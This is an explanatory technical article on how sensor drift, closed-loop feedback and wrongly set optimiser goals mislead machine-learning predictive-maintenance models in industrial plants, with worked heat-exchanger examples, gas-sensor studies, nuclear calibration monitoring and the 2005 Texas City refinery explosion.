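# How machine-learning predictive maintenance fails in industrial control systems

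## How maintenance models and supervisory control fit into a plant

Predictive maintenance means scheduling repairs based on an estimate of a machine's present condition and when it is likely to fail. Manufacturers, oil and gas companies and transport operators use it for pumps, motors, turbines and similar equipment. For a long time, the estimate came mostly from specialists who read vibration measurements or oil samples. Increasingly, it comes from machine learning, in which engineers fit a statistical model to past sensor readings and then run it on new ones.

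A maintenance model gets its readings from the plant's industrial control system, the sensors, controllers, valves and motors that keep temperatures, pressures and flows where the operators want them. In some plants, machine learning also chooses the settings at which equipment runs, in a layer of the control system that engineers call supervisory control. Maintenance models and supervisory control do different jobs but depend on the same sensors, so one faulty thermometer can cause errors in both.

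Downtime costs plants a lot of money, though nobody knows exactly how much. *A Systematic Review of Anomaly and Fault Detection Using Machine Learning* (Zaidi, Shenfield and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that downtime takes between 5% and 20% of production time.

### When to repair

The simplest policy is reactive maintenance, which means running a machine until it breaks. This makes sense for equipment the plant can do without for a day. For anything critical, it leads to unplanned stoppages, emergency repair bills and risks to safety (Jamshidi, Kim and Arif, 2025, *A Survey of Predictive Maintenance Methods*).

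Scheduled maintenance, also called preventive maintenance, follows the calendar or a count of operating cycles. *Research Suggests Significant Benefits to Investing in Advanced Machinery Maintenance* (2020), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares it to changing a car's oil every three months or 3,000 miles. Scheduled maintenance makes breakdowns rarer, but technicians replace parts that would have lasted for years and, as Zaidi and colleagues point out, still miss failures that develop between inspections.

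Predictive maintenance tracks several variables to signal when equipment needs service, as a newer car does when its oil needs changing. Some plants order a repair when a reading crosses a fixed limit. Jamshidi and colleagues count this as predictive, but Zaidi and colleagues treat it as a separate, partly reactive practice because readings often cross the limit only after the damage has begun.

In the survey that NIST reported in 2020, the average American manufacturing establishment's maintenance was 45.7% reactive, 31.8% preventive and 17.3% predictive. Those figures are old, and a newer survey calls for some caution because it comes from MaintainX, which sells maintenance software. MaintainX surveyed 2,234 maintenance and operations leaders in the US and Canada for 2026. Of these, 64% said they had a preventive programme, yet half of the teams spent less than 40% of their time on planned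 work.

NIST associated predictive maintenance with 15% less downtime among establishments that relied mainly on preventive and predictive methods. This correlation is some evidence that predictive maintenance helps, but firms that buy sensors and hire analysts may run better plants for other reasons.

Scheduled maintenance is wasteful, but it does not depend on any sensor. When a plant drops a routine inspection because a model's estimate looks good, it also loses a chance for a technician to find that the estimate is wrong, and averages do not capture this loss.

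### One temperature reading, from the pipe to the repair order

A heat exchanger transfers heat between two fluids that flow on either side of a metal wall and never mix. In this invented example with round numbers, a hot process stream flows through one side and cooling water through the other. The stream should leave at 60 °C, and the safe limit is 65 °C. A thermometer in the outlet pipe measures the stream's temperature. A valve on the coolant line controls the water flow and starts 50% open, with the exchanger clean.

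A reading from that thermometer passes through several layers of equipment before anyone orders a repair. Engineers commonly describe these layers with the Purdue model, which runs from the plant's machinery (level 0) up to the company's business computers (levels 4 and 5). A table in 2025 guidance from the American and Australian cyber agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and their partners places uses of AI on the same levels.

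The thermometer and the valve belong to level 0. The reading goes first to a controller at level 1, a small dedicated computer. The controller has a target value, called the setpoint, which here is 60 °C. It opens the valve a little if the reading is 61 °C and closes it a little if the reading is 59 °C. A few seconds later a new reading arrives and the cycle repeats. This is a closed loop, because the controller keeps using new measurements to adjust the process toward the target. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) contrasts it with an open loop, in which established settings determine the output. An open-loop version of the exchanger would leave the valve at 50% regardless of the temperature.

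A closed loop therefore produces two numbers worth watching, the temperature and the control effort. Control effort is what the controller does to hold the setpoint, and the example measures it by valve position.

Both numbers go up to level 2, where operators watch the process on screens and can change the setpoint. Supervisory software also runs at this level. In NIST's description of refineries and chemical plants, a supervisory controller sends setpoints to the field controllers and requests data from them. The loops can be nested, so that a measurement in one determines the setpoint of another.

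At level 3, a data historian, which is a database for time-stamped process readings, stores the temperature and valve position along with thousands of other signals. The maintenance model usually runs at this level too. Its only input is a table of readings from the historian, so it can check a reading for errors only by comparing it with the others.

If the model's output indicates that the exchanger needs cleaning, a planner reviews it, checks when the plant can spare the unit, and issues a repair order, often through business software at level 4. A technician cleans the exchanger and records the job. Maintenance models are trained on two kinds of data, which Jamshidi and colleagues distinguish as condition-monitoring data (temperatures, pressures, vibration) and event data (breakdowns and maintenance work). A repair order prompted by the model therefore becomes part of the data engineers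 use to train its successor.

### What the models compute

Anomaly detection needs the least information. An anomaly detector scores how far recent sensor readings are from normal operation and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers can build one from records of healthy operation alone, which helps because most plants have plenty of those and few failures.

Many detectors use residuals, the differences between measured values and the values a model predicted. For the exchanger, engineers might train a model on data from the first months after a cleaning to predict the valve position from the stream's flow, its inlet temperature and the cooling water temperature. If the model predicts 50% and the valve is at 58%, the residual is 8 percentage points. Whether that triggers an alarm depends on the threshold someone has set. The alarm doesn't identify the cause, because a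 dirty exchanger, a sticking valve and a faulty flow meter could all produce the same residual.

Fault diagnosis takes similar readings as input and outputs the name of a fault. To learn the names, the model usually needs past examples that someone has labelled, such as weeks of fouling or weeks with a sticking valve. Zaidi and colleagues point out that diagnosis classifies only known faults. The model can't name a fault that never appeared in its training records, so plants also run anomaly detection.

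Estimating remaining useful life is the most ambitious of the three tasks. Remaining useful life is the operating time left before a component no longer does its job, or, as a formula,

RUL(t) = t_end − t,

where t is the present and t_end is the moment at which useful life ends. The input is the history of readings up to now, and the output is a length of time. Somebody first has to decide what counts as the end. For the exchanger a sensible choice is the day on which a fully open valve can no longer hold the stream at 60 °C.

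Jamshidi and colleagues describe two ways to estimate the time remaining. One trains a model to predict it directly from an index of wear. The other forecasts the readings and finds when they will cross a limit. For example, if the valve has gone from 50% to 60% open in 100 days, a straight line through those points reaches 100% in another 400 days. That estimate is probably too long, because each increase in coolant adds less cooling than the last, so the valve will tend to open faster as the exchanger gets worse. Related models estimate the probability of failure within a fixed window, such as the next 30 days, which is often all a planner needs.

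All three tasks assume that the plant still resembles the plant in the training data. A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it now receives is called distribution shift, and it can occur without a fault. For example, a model trained on winter data, when the cooling water was cold, will produce a large residual in July when warmer water requires the valve to be 65% open, even though the exchanger is clean.

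Supervisory control takes the present state of the plant, perhaps with a forecast of demand or weather, and outputs a new setpoint or a command to switch a pump on or off. It sits above the controllers that track the setpoints and leaves the second-by-second work to them. A maintenance model's estimate of remaining useful life can be checked against when the machine fails, if the plant lets it run that long, but a setpoint has no true value to check against and can only be better or worse for a goal that a person had to write down.

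### Three ways for the exchanger to go wrong

The thermometer can develop sensor drift, a slow change in the difference between a sensor's reading and the true value. Suppose that over a year it comes to read 2 °C low. The controller still holds the reading at 60 °C, so the stream now leaves at 62 °C while the operators' screen shows 60 °C. The valve is slightly less open than before, because cooling the stream to 62 °C takes less coolant than cooling it to 60 °C, so a maintenance model would rate the exchanger as healthy.

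The exchanger can foul. Fouling is the build-up of solids on the surface through which the heat passes, and it is a form of degradation, the gradual loss of a component's function. A standard relation shows its effect:

Q = U × A × ΔT.

Here Q is the heat that crosses the wall each second, A is the wall's area, ΔT is the average temperature difference between the two fluids, and U is the heat transfer coefficient, a measure of how easily heat gets through. Fouling lowers U. The exchanger must still move the same Q to keep the stream at 60 °C, so ΔT has to rise. The controller raises it by opening the valve. More water then flows through and warms up less on the way, which widens the temperature difference between the fluids. The outlet temperature stays at 60 °C until the valve is fully open, and only then starts to climb.

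No ordinary instrument measures U. Several works make this point, including *Fast Bayesian equipment condition monitoring via simulation based inference* (2026), which lists fouling resistance among the quantities that engineers must infer from other readings. The closest published match to the invented exchanger is a simulation in *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data*, by Anantharaman, Gonzalez Rojas and colleagues (2025). The simulated exchanger heats a stream, and its controller compensates for fouling by raising the hot fluid's inlet temperature. The invented exchanger cools its stream instead, but its controller makes the same kind of compensation.

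A plant can also give an optimiser the wrong goal. For example, managers might install supervisory software above the controller and set it to minimise the energy used to pump coolant. The software can save energy by raising the setpoint from 60 °C to 64 °C, but this reduces the margin below the safe limit from five degrees to one. This can happen even if the thermometer is accurate, the exchanger is clean and the controller tracks the new setpoint correctly.

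These causes can also combine. If the software chooses a setpoint of 64 °C and the thermometer reads 2 °C low, the stream leaves at 66 °C, which is over the limit, but the screen still shows 64 °C.

### Models that advise and models that act

In a typical monitoring system, as NIST describes it, a person links the sensors to the valves and motors, with no direct connection between them. Most maintenance models fit that description, since their output is a message to a planner.

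Supervisory software can advise operators or send its results directly to the control system. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* (2026) describes a current advisory case at the German chemical company's sites in Marl and Antwerp. The models recommend operating conditions that should minimise energy use within the product specifications, and operators review the recommendations before they adjust anything. In a before-and-after comparison, average daily steam use in one distillation process was 6% lower after operators got such a dashboard in late 2024. Evonik is also developing automatic transfer of the results to the control system, without an operator in between.

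Other systems have no person between the model and the controls. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports live trials in which a learned program supplied setpoints to the cooling plants of two commercial buildings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the program handed control back to the existing rules when no available action was safe. Both works call the setpoints recommendations, but they went to a control system. An intermediate arrangement is shadow mode, in which a model runs on live data but its output does not affect the plant. The learned valve controllers in *From Data to Valves* (2026) have so far run only in this mode.

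An advisory model's errors affect the plant through what people do or fail to do. If the model falsely reports fouling in the exchanger, a technician opens it and finds clean metal, which wastes a day but exposes the mistake. A missed warning is worse because the planner has no recommendation to review, so nobody orders a cleaning and the fouling continues for weeks.

When a model changes a setpoint directly, its error affects the plant by the next control cycle, which can last from milliseconds to minutes according to NIST. The lower-level controller will hold a bad setpoint as accurately as a good one. The model also changes the data it later receives. After a month with the stream at 64 °C, the historian's latest month of data does not show how the exchanger behaves at 60 °C.

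## How sensor drift corrupts predictions

In the heat exchanger example, the damage a faulty thermometer does depends on the kind of error and on whether a controller acts on the reading.

### Five sensor faults

One equation covers most of what can go wrong with a sensor:

y(t) = (1 + g(t)) × x(t) + b(t) + ε(t).

Here x is the true value at time t, y is the reading, g is the gain error, b is the bias and ε is random noise. In a perfect sensor g, b and ε are all zero.

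A bias is a constant error. A thermometer with a bias of +2 °C reads 62 °C when the stream is at 60 °C, and 82 °C when it is at 80 °C. A gain error grows with the measured quantity, so a thermometer with g = 0.05 reads 63 °C at 60 °C and 84 °C at 80 °C. Drift means b or g changes slowly over time. Rising noise means the readings scatter more widely but are still right on average. A stuck sensor repeats one value whatever the process does. In the equation, this corresponds to g = −1, a constant b and no noise.

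The causes of drift are mostly physical. For metal-oxide gas sensors, *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (2021) names ageing, in which the sensor's surface slowly reorganises, and poisoning, in which earlier gases or other contamination bind to it. *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (Schaller, Kruse and colleagues, 2025) notes that ageing can also make a sensor less sensitive, which is a gain error. Some faults start outside the sensor. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists communication outages, synchronisation failures and errors in the data-preparation software. AMS, a Tennessee company that monitors instruments for nuclear plants, has found blockages in the narrow lines that connect pressure sensors to the process. A blocked line makes the reading sluggish, and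 the equation above doesn't cover this because y then depends on earlier values of x.

Sensor drift often follows a simple pattern. *A Time-to-Failure Aligned Methodological Framework for Sensor Degradation Analysis* (Ketmaneechairat, 2026) reports, from a literature review, that pressure sensors mostly drift linearly and occasionally exponentially. Sensors of the same type often drift in the same form and differ mainly in rate. Drift can therefore be hard to distinguish from machine wear, which can follow the same patterns, and identical sensors can go wrong together.

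### From a wrong reading to a wrong prediction

A trained model is a function f of its inputs. If input number i carries a small error δ, the output changes by roughly

Δf ≈ (∂f/∂xᵢ) × δ,

where ∂f/∂xᵢ is the model's sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes for each unit of change in that input.

Suppose the previous section's model raises its prediction of the exchanger's valve position by 2 percentage points for each extra degree in the stream's inlet temperature. If the inlet thermometer drifts to read 3 °C high, the prediction will be 6 points too high. When fouling has opened the valve from 50% to 58%, the residual should be 8 points. But the model predicts 56% instead of 50%, so the residual is only 2 points and an alarm set at 5 does not go off.

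The formula holds for small errors and smooth models. A decision tree, which sorts cases by whether each reading is above or below some cut-off, may not change its output until the error pushes a reading over a cut-off, and then the output jumps. When several inputs are wrong, their effects add up and may partly cancel.

A constant bias can be harmless. If the inlet thermometer read 3 °C high throughout the training data and still does, the model has fitted the relationship between the biased reading and the valve. The δ that matters is the change in bias since training. Drift is therefore a worse problem than constant bias, and correcting an old bias can make predictions less accurate if the model was trained with it.

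Drift especially affects estimates of remaining useful life, because many of them extrapolate a trend. In the earlier example, the valve went from 50% to 60% open in 100 days, and a straight line gave another 400 days before it would be fully open. If the valve's position sensor had read 2 points too high all along, the slope would be unchanged and the estimate would fall only to 380 days. If the error had instead grown steadily from zero to 2 points over the 100 days, the valve would seem to have moved 12 points instead of 10, and the estimate would fall to about 317 days. The same drift in the other direction would raise the estimate to 525 days. The reading on day 100 is off by 2 points in all three cases, but drift changes the estimate several times as much because it also changes the slope.

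Drift therefore leads to early repairs if it shifts readings in the direction of wear, and to late repairs if it shifts them the other way. A life model has little protection against either, because developers usually look for sensors with a steady trend over a machine's life. Ketmaneechairat's framework retains a sensor if its readings have a statistically significant trend over the number of operating cycles, and rates it higher if the trend never reverses. A steadily drifting sensor would meet both criteria. Xu, Guo and Saleh (2021) add in *Accurate Remaining Useful Life Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* that sensors rarely capture a machine's full state, so two machines with similar readings may differ in health if they reached those readings by different paths.

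### Drift inside a closed loop

The exchanger's outlet thermometer is part of a closed loop, so its errors change the process itself. The discussion so far has assumed that sensor errors don't affect the process.

Suppose a temperature sensor is accurate at first but reads too high by an additional 0.1 °C each week. After one week, a stream at 60 °C would give a reading of 60.1 °C. The controller opens the coolant valve slightly, the stream cools to 59.9 °C, and the reading returns to 60 °C. This repeats every week, so the stream is at 59 °C after 10 weeks and 58 °C after 20. The data historian records a constant 60 °C throughout.

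In general, if the controller holds the reading at a setpoint r, and the noise averages out, the true value settles at

x = (r − b) / (1 + g).

If the valve had not moved, the same drift would have made the reading climb to 62 °C while the stream stayed at 60 °C, and an operator might have questioned it. Under feedback control, the valve moves to hold the reading at its setpoint, so the temperature record looks normal while the product's actual temperature drifts.

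The valve position still gives some evidence of the drift. If each extra degree of cooling takes 3 percentage points of valve opening, after 20 weeks the valve is at 56% instead of 50%. A maintenance model would probably attribute the difference to fouling, and a technician would then open the exchanger and find it clean.

The opposite drift is more dangerous. After 20 weeks, the thermometer reads 2 °C low, and the valve of a clean exchanger would have closed to 44%. If the exchanger has also fouled enough over those weeks to open the valve 6 points, the two effects cancel. The valve is at 50% and the reading is 60 °C, just as on the day after the last cleaning, but the stream is 2 °C too hot and the exchanger is dirty. At the same rate of drift, the stream reaches the 65 °C safe limit after 50 weeks, while the screen still shows 60 °C.

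A stuck thermometer is even worse. If it sticks at 59.8 °C, the stream reads as slightly too cold, so the controller closes the coolant valve a little more every cycle until no coolant flows. If it sticks at exactly 60 °C, the valve stops moving and the loop no longer controls anything, though the screen still shows the stream at its target temperature.

These results follow from the arithmetic of feedback alone, but measuring how much drift harms a trained model requires data.

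### What years of gas-sensor readings show

The best-known data on real drift come from gas sensors. Schaller and colleagues used a public dataset in which 16 metal-oxide sensors in a test chamber measured six gases over 36 months. Its 13,910 recordings are divided into ten batches, ordered by time. The experimenters left a five-month gap in the recordings so that the sensors would become contaminated. The model's task is to identify the gas.

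Most earlier studies had tested their models with ten-fold cross-validation. Researchers shuffle all the recordings, divide them into ten parts, train the model on nine and test it on the tenth, then repeat until every part has been used for testing. Tested this way, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) reached an F1 score of 0.98. The F1 score combines the share of a model's identifications that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

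Schaller and colleagues then changed only the data split, training on the first five batches, which cover 16 months, and testing on the last five. The random forest fell to 0.56, a support vector machine fell from 0.98 to 0.43, and a decision tree fell from 0.97 to 0.40. An ensemble that the dataset's creators had designed to compensate for drift fell from 0.98 to 0.29. The paper's proposed method, an automatically tuned combination of models, did best at 0.76, down from 0.99.

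Shuffling hides the effect of sensor drift because it puts recordings from the same month into both training and test data. The test therefore never includes drift that was absent from training. A model running in a plant always faces such drift, because its readings are collected after the training data.

Drift probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The time-ordered test trains on 3,633 recordings, compared with about 12,500 in each round of cross-validation, and the mix of gases is uneven. The comparison also leaves out several older families of drift correction, because Schaller and colleagues judged them hard to adapt to a task with six gases. The result therefore doesn't prove that drift compensation fails in general, but it does show that a score of 0.98 from shuffled data is weak evidence of later performance.

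The paper also reports that several models kept fairly high accuracy when they were retrained as each new batch arrived. Retraining is easy for gases because a technician can inject a known gas whenever the model needs a labelled example, but a maintenance model would need new failures to provide those examples.

A second gas dataset, recorded in a wind tunnel over 16 months, has a different flaw, because the timing of its trials made slow sensor drift correlate with which gas was present. *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* found that the baseline signal alone was enough to identify trials with specific gases, even after subtracting the average of each trial's first few readings. According to the paper, the accuracies published on this dataset are probably far too optimistic.

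Something similar could happen when a model predicts remaining useful life. If a sensor is installed with a new machine and stays on it, its drift tracks the machine's age, and a model can use the drift to estimate that age. The model would score well on historical records and fail when someone replaced the sensor. This is an inference from the gas studies' data, and the studies did not test it.

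### Tests with injected faults

Few plants keep records of exactly when and how far their sensors drifted, so researchers often take good data and add faults. Windmann and colleagues did this on four real datasets, including one from a wind turbine at the Penmanshiel wind farm. The turbine models received 96 hours of history from 65 channels and had to predict power output six hours ahead. The researchers then corrupted the history in eight ways, one at a time, including drift, noise, spikes, stuck sensors and gaps, and left the true outcome unchanged. They scored each model by the ratio

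D = (error with faulty inputs) / (error with clean inputs),

where error means the average squared forecast error, and took the worst of the eight faults.

The models that were most accurate on clean data were often not the most accurate under faults. On the turbine, two models slightly beat a third on clean data, but the third had the lowest error when the sensors were faulty. On a dataset of motorway traffic, the most accurate model on clean data was the second most fragile. Even the simplest method, which repeats the last reading, had a 32% higher error on the turbine under the fault that affected it most, because the last reading was corrupted.

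No remedy worked on every dataset. Training on inputs designed to cause errors made models less fragile on the turbine and air-quality data but more fragile on the traffic data. A method that rescales each window of inputs lowered the error on clean data for two datasets but made models more fragile on all four. A plant that chose this method for its accuracy on clean data would have ended up with a model that performed worse when its inputs were faulty.

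Noise tended to do more harm than drift in the turbine and air-quality data, but this is weak evidence that drift matters less in practice. The injected drift was an offset of at most 0.75 standard deviations within a 96-hour window, and drift that builds up over a year would look almost constant in that window. Windmann and colleagues also chose the fault sizes to make datasets comparable, did not estimate how often such faults occur, and excluded closed-loop effects.

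Tests of remaining-useful-life models are narrower. *Physically-Constrained Mamba-SDE for Remaining Useful Life Prediction under Irregular Observations* (2026) describes a scheme that randomly drops readings from each sensor and adds noise that grows as the machine wears. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025) reports a test that added three kinds of noise to data from two sets of bearings. The predictions barely changed for one set. For the other, they became slightly worse in two of three operating conditions but still followed the long-term decline. One kind of noise ranged from −0.003 to 0.05, so it also added a small constant bias of about 0.02.

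Neither scheme adds a slow drift, the fault most likely to resemble wear. None of these works documents drift misleading a deployed maintenance model in a plant. The claim that this can happen rests on laboratory data, simulated faults and the arithmetic above.

### A misleading level reading at Texas City

People trusted a plausible but false reading in an accident at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005, though no machine learning was involved. An explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) published its findings two years later.

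The explosion followed the restart of a 170-foot distillation tower. According to the CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), operators pumped liquid hydrocarbons into the tower for more than three hours while the valve that should have let liquid out was closed. The tower's level transmitter measured only a five-foot span near the bottom. Once the liquid rose above that span, the transmitter could not measure the liquid's height, and its reading began to fall.

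| Time | Level on the screen | Level the reading implied | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 ft | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

Ten minutes after the last of these readings, liquid spilled over the top of the tower. It escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which ignited at 1:20 p.m.

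The Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* reports that the transmitter was miscalibrated, with a setting from data sheets that had probably not changed since 1975, so the error was not slow drift. The reading probably fell because the furnace was heating the liquid and making it less dense. Many level transmitters derive the level from the weight or buoyancy of the liquid beside them, so once liquid covers the whole span, the output depends on density.

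The operator had reason to trust the level shown on the screen. In his experience, the level dropped as the tower warmed up, and crews routinely kept the level well above the 50% in the written procedure. An anomaly detector trained on those earlier startups might well have rated this one as normal too.

The backups had also failed. One high-level alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on throughout, but a second, independent one never sounded. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been unreadable for years. Operators had reported before the restart that the transmitter was inaccurate, but supervisors postponed the repair because the schedule left too little time for it.

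Other instruments contradicted the falling level reading. At 10:10 a.m. the control system showed about 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. The outflow figure was false, since probably nothing was leaving, but even with that error the tower should have been gaining about 660 barrels an hour, or roughly 30 feet of liquid. The false level reading was one of many causes. The CSB also criticised the control display for not making the imbalance clear, as well as fatigue, poor handover between shifts, thin staffing and cost-cutting.

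### Recalibration and spare sensors

The most direct remedy for drift is recalibration: a technician compares the sensor with a trusted reference and corrects it. This removes the accumulated error, but drift can build up again before the next visit. According to AMS, US nuclear plants have to check their pressure transmitters by hand at the end of each fuel cycle, usually every 18 to 24 months. At 0.1 °C a week, the exchanger's thermometer would be off by 7.8 °C after 18 months, well past the five-degree safety margin.

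Calibrating sensors more often can also introduce faults. *A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension*, from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, lists transmitters damaged by pressure surges, air trapped in their sensing lines, and valves that technicians leave in the wrong position.

Redundant sensors give a continuous check for drift. With two thermometers in the same pipe, a growing difference shows that one is wrong, though not which. With three, the middle reading stays close to the truth if only one drifts. The average is less robust, because one thermometer reading 3 °C high raises it by 1 °C. These methods fail when the sensors share a cause of failure. Three thermometers of the same model and age, in the same hot stream, may all drift the same way.

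### Predicting each sensor from the others

Most plants can't afford three of every sensor, but their instruments overlap in what they measure. A vessel's level, for example, changes with the difference between flow in and flow out, as at Texas City. Engineers can train a model to predict each sensor's reading from the others and treat a sensor as suspect when its reading departs from the prediction.

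Each prediction depends on other sensors, which may be faulty. If the prediction for a good sensor gives weight w to a faulty one with an error of b, the good sensor's residual shifts by −w × b. The error carries into the estimates for healthy sensors, and the alarm may identify the wrong instrument.

In a hypothetical case, thermometers A, B and C measure the same stream, and the model predicts each one's reading as the average of the other two.

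| Which thermometers read 3 °C high | Residual of A | Residual of B | Residual of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | +3.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| A and B | +1.5 | +1.5 | −3.0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A drifts, all three residuals move, and an alarm set at 1 °C would go off for all three thermometers. A still has the largest residual, so an engineer could remove it and recompute. When A and B drift together, C has the largest residual even though it is the only accurate thermometer. Removing C stops the alarms because A and B agree with each other. When all three drift together, the residuals don't change, so no alarm goes off.

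Real models use more sensors and weight them unequally, which can reduce the effect of one bad input, or increase it if the model relies heavily on the sensor that fails. The model also learns from past operation how the sensor readings relate, so a change in the plant can produce residuals even when every sensor is working correctly.

### Calibration monitoring in nuclear plants

The nuclear industry has used such cross-checks the longest, and calls them online monitoring. The method analyses transmitter data already stored in the plant's computer to find which transmitters have drifted and need calibration. It is mainly statistical, and much of it is older than the machine-learning models that plants now buy.

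The main example is Sizewell B in England. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Plant Application of On-Line Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension of Safety-Related Instruments* (2006) describes a project there that covered pressure, level and flow transmitters in the plant's protection systems. According to the American Nuclear Society, Sizewell B now calibrates only the transmitters that monitoring finds to have drifted too far, plus one from each redundant set. The plant still calibrates the extra one manually to catch drift that the whole set shares (the last row of the table above), because it did not find a way to detect such drift by software.

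American plants were slower to adopt the approach. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved it in 2000 subject to 14 conditions, but the industry found a few of them too restrictive and expensive to be worth it, according to the Department of Energy's *Resolving the Regulatory Issues with Implementation of Online Monitoring Technologies*. NRC staff accepted a revised method from AMS in August 2021. AMS has since announced NRC approval to implement the method, the next step towards deployment.

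Much of the favourable evidence for online monitoring comes from one vendor, AMS, which claims that a typical large reactor could avoid about 100 calibrations per fuel cycle. AMS also prepared the Sizewell B report for EPRI. Its *Online Monitoring Technology to Extend Calibration Intervals of Nuclear Plant Pressure Transmitters* (2021) includes the regulator's questions. In one of them, the regulator calls the comparison between monitoring and manual calibration at Sizewell B and at McGuire, an American plant, "anecdotal evidence". The regulator also points to a small number of cases of non-conservative drift, meaning drift that makes conditions look safer than they are.

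Still, this is field experience with real transmitters over many years, which the machine-learning studies lack. Whether it applies to other industries depends mostly on whether they have redundant sensors. A reactor's protection system has several transmitters measuring the same pressure, but the exchanger has only one outlet thermometer. The best check on that thermometer is a model that uses the valve position, the flows and the other temperatures. The model can detect that the reading is no longer consistent with the valve position, but fouling would produce the same mismatch.

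## How feedback control hides wearing components

When a heat exchanger fouls, a controller that holds its outlet at 60 °C has to open the coolant valve further and keep it there until someone cleans the exchanger. The fouling shows in the valve position but not in the temperature, so a maintenance model that receives only the temperature can't detect it.

### From the temperature to the valve

Some algebra shows how much of a disturbance still reaches the temperature. Let d be the change in outlet temperature that a disturbance would cause if the valve stayed still, and y the change that actually occurs. P is the change in temperature for each unit of control effort u, and C is the controller's response to each degree of error. With u counted as positive when it warms the stream,

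y = d + P × u and u = −C × y.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

y = d / (1 + PC).

If PC is 9, a disturbance that would have warmed the stream by 5 °C warms it by only 0.5 °C. A controller that responds only to the present error always leaves some error. Industrial controllers therefore commonly add integral action, which keeps moving the valve as long as any error remains. In steady state this has the same effect as an infinite C, so y falls to zero and u settles at −d/P. The disturbance is then visible only in the valve position, not in the temperature.

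The formula needs two qualifications. First, a sudden disturbance gets through before the controller can react, whereas fouling builds up over weeks, so the loop cancels it almost perfectly. Second, fouling changes P rather than just adding to the temperature, but for small changes the effect shrinks by the same factor, 1/(1 + PC). *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (Esna Ashari and Feron, 2018) states more generally that feedback weakens a fault's effect on a system, making the fault harder to detect.

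### Fifty weeks of fouling

A simplified model of the exchanger shows how long the temperature can stay flat. Its cooling is k × v, where k is the exchanger's effectiveness and v is the valve opening. The stream needs cooling of 0.5, so the controller sets the valve at v = 0.5/k. A clean exchanger has k = 1, and fouling lowers k by 0.01 a week. As in the drift example, cooling the stream by 1 °C takes 3 percentage points of valve opening on a clean exchanger, so a cooling shortfall of 0.03 leaves the stream 1 °C too warm.

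| Week | Effectiveness k | Valve opening | Outlet temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% | 60 °C |
| 25 | 0.75 | 67% | 60 °C |
| 40 | 0.60 | 83% | 60 °C |
| 50 | 0.50 | 100% | 60 °C |
| 56 | 0.44 | 100% | 62 °C |
| 65 | 0.35 | 100% | 65 °C |

The stream's temperature stays constant for 50 weeks. Then the valve reaches the end of its travel, and the stream warms by 1 °C every three weeks until it reaches the safe limit in week 65.

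The valve gives much earlier notice, but its movement is easy to misread because it speeds up. By week 25 it has opened about 17 percentage points, and a straight line through that change predicts another 50 weeks before it is fully open, when only 25 remain. In this model, a line drawn from the start always predicts twice the true remaining time. Engineers can avoid the error by converting each valve position back to k = 0.5/v and extrapolating k, which falls in a straight line. For the valve that went from 50% to 60% open in 100 days, this gives 200 more days instead of the 400 estimated earlier. Real valves rarely pass coolant in exact proportion to their opening, so a plant would have to measure that relationship first.

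The steady outlet temperature also hides a loss of spare capacity. A clean exchanger can deliver twice the cooling the stream normally needs, but by week 40 it can deliver only 20% more than the stream needs. Suppose the stream then arrives hotter than usual and needs 40% more cooling. On a clean exchanger, the valve would open to 70% and the outlet would stay at 60 °C. In week 40, the valve would open fully and the outlet would still reach about 63 °C. Under normal conditions, the temperature would not start to rise until week 50.

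### Fouling, drift or a worn valve

A rising valve command does not prove that the exchanger is fouling. Fouling brings the valve to 56% in week 11, the same position as on the clean exchanger whose thermometer had drifted to read 2 °C high. The control system would also command 56% on a clean exchanger if a worn linkage between the valve and its motor let the valve open only to 50%. In all three cases the historian stores a temperature of 60 °C and a valve command of 56%.

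An engineer can tell them apart by also measuring the coolant flow and checking the outlet temperature with an independent thermometer. The figures below assume that the flow is proportional to the valve's actual opening.

| Cause | Coolant flow, share of maximum | Independent outlet temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Fouling | 56% | 60 °C |
| Thermometer reads 2 °C high | 56% | 58 °C |
| Worn valve linkage | 50% | 60 °C |

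A plant without a second outlet thermometer can use a heat balance instead. Apart from small losses, the heat the stream gives up must match the heat the coolant gains, which is the coolant's flow times its heat capacity times its temperature rise. If the outlet thermometer reads high, the stream appears to lose less heat than the coolant gains. The check needs a coolant flow meter and thermometers at both ends of the coolant line, and an error in any of them can produce a false mismatch.

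This diagnosis comes from a calculation with round numbers, not a plant trial, and it assumes a single cause. Warmer cooling water or a larger stream would also make the controller open the valve, so engineers have to compare periods with similar conditions. Some valve wear has the opposite effect. If erosion enlarges the passage through the valve, more coolant flows at the same position and the controller closes the valve slightly, so the valve position no longer shows all of the fouling either.

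### Masked faults in a simulated chemical plant

Researchers often study these effects on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant based on a real one at Eastman Chemical Company. It has a reactor, a condenser, a compressor, a separator and a stripper. The standard dataset contains 52 variables, including 41 measurements and 11 control efforts such as valve positions and flows.

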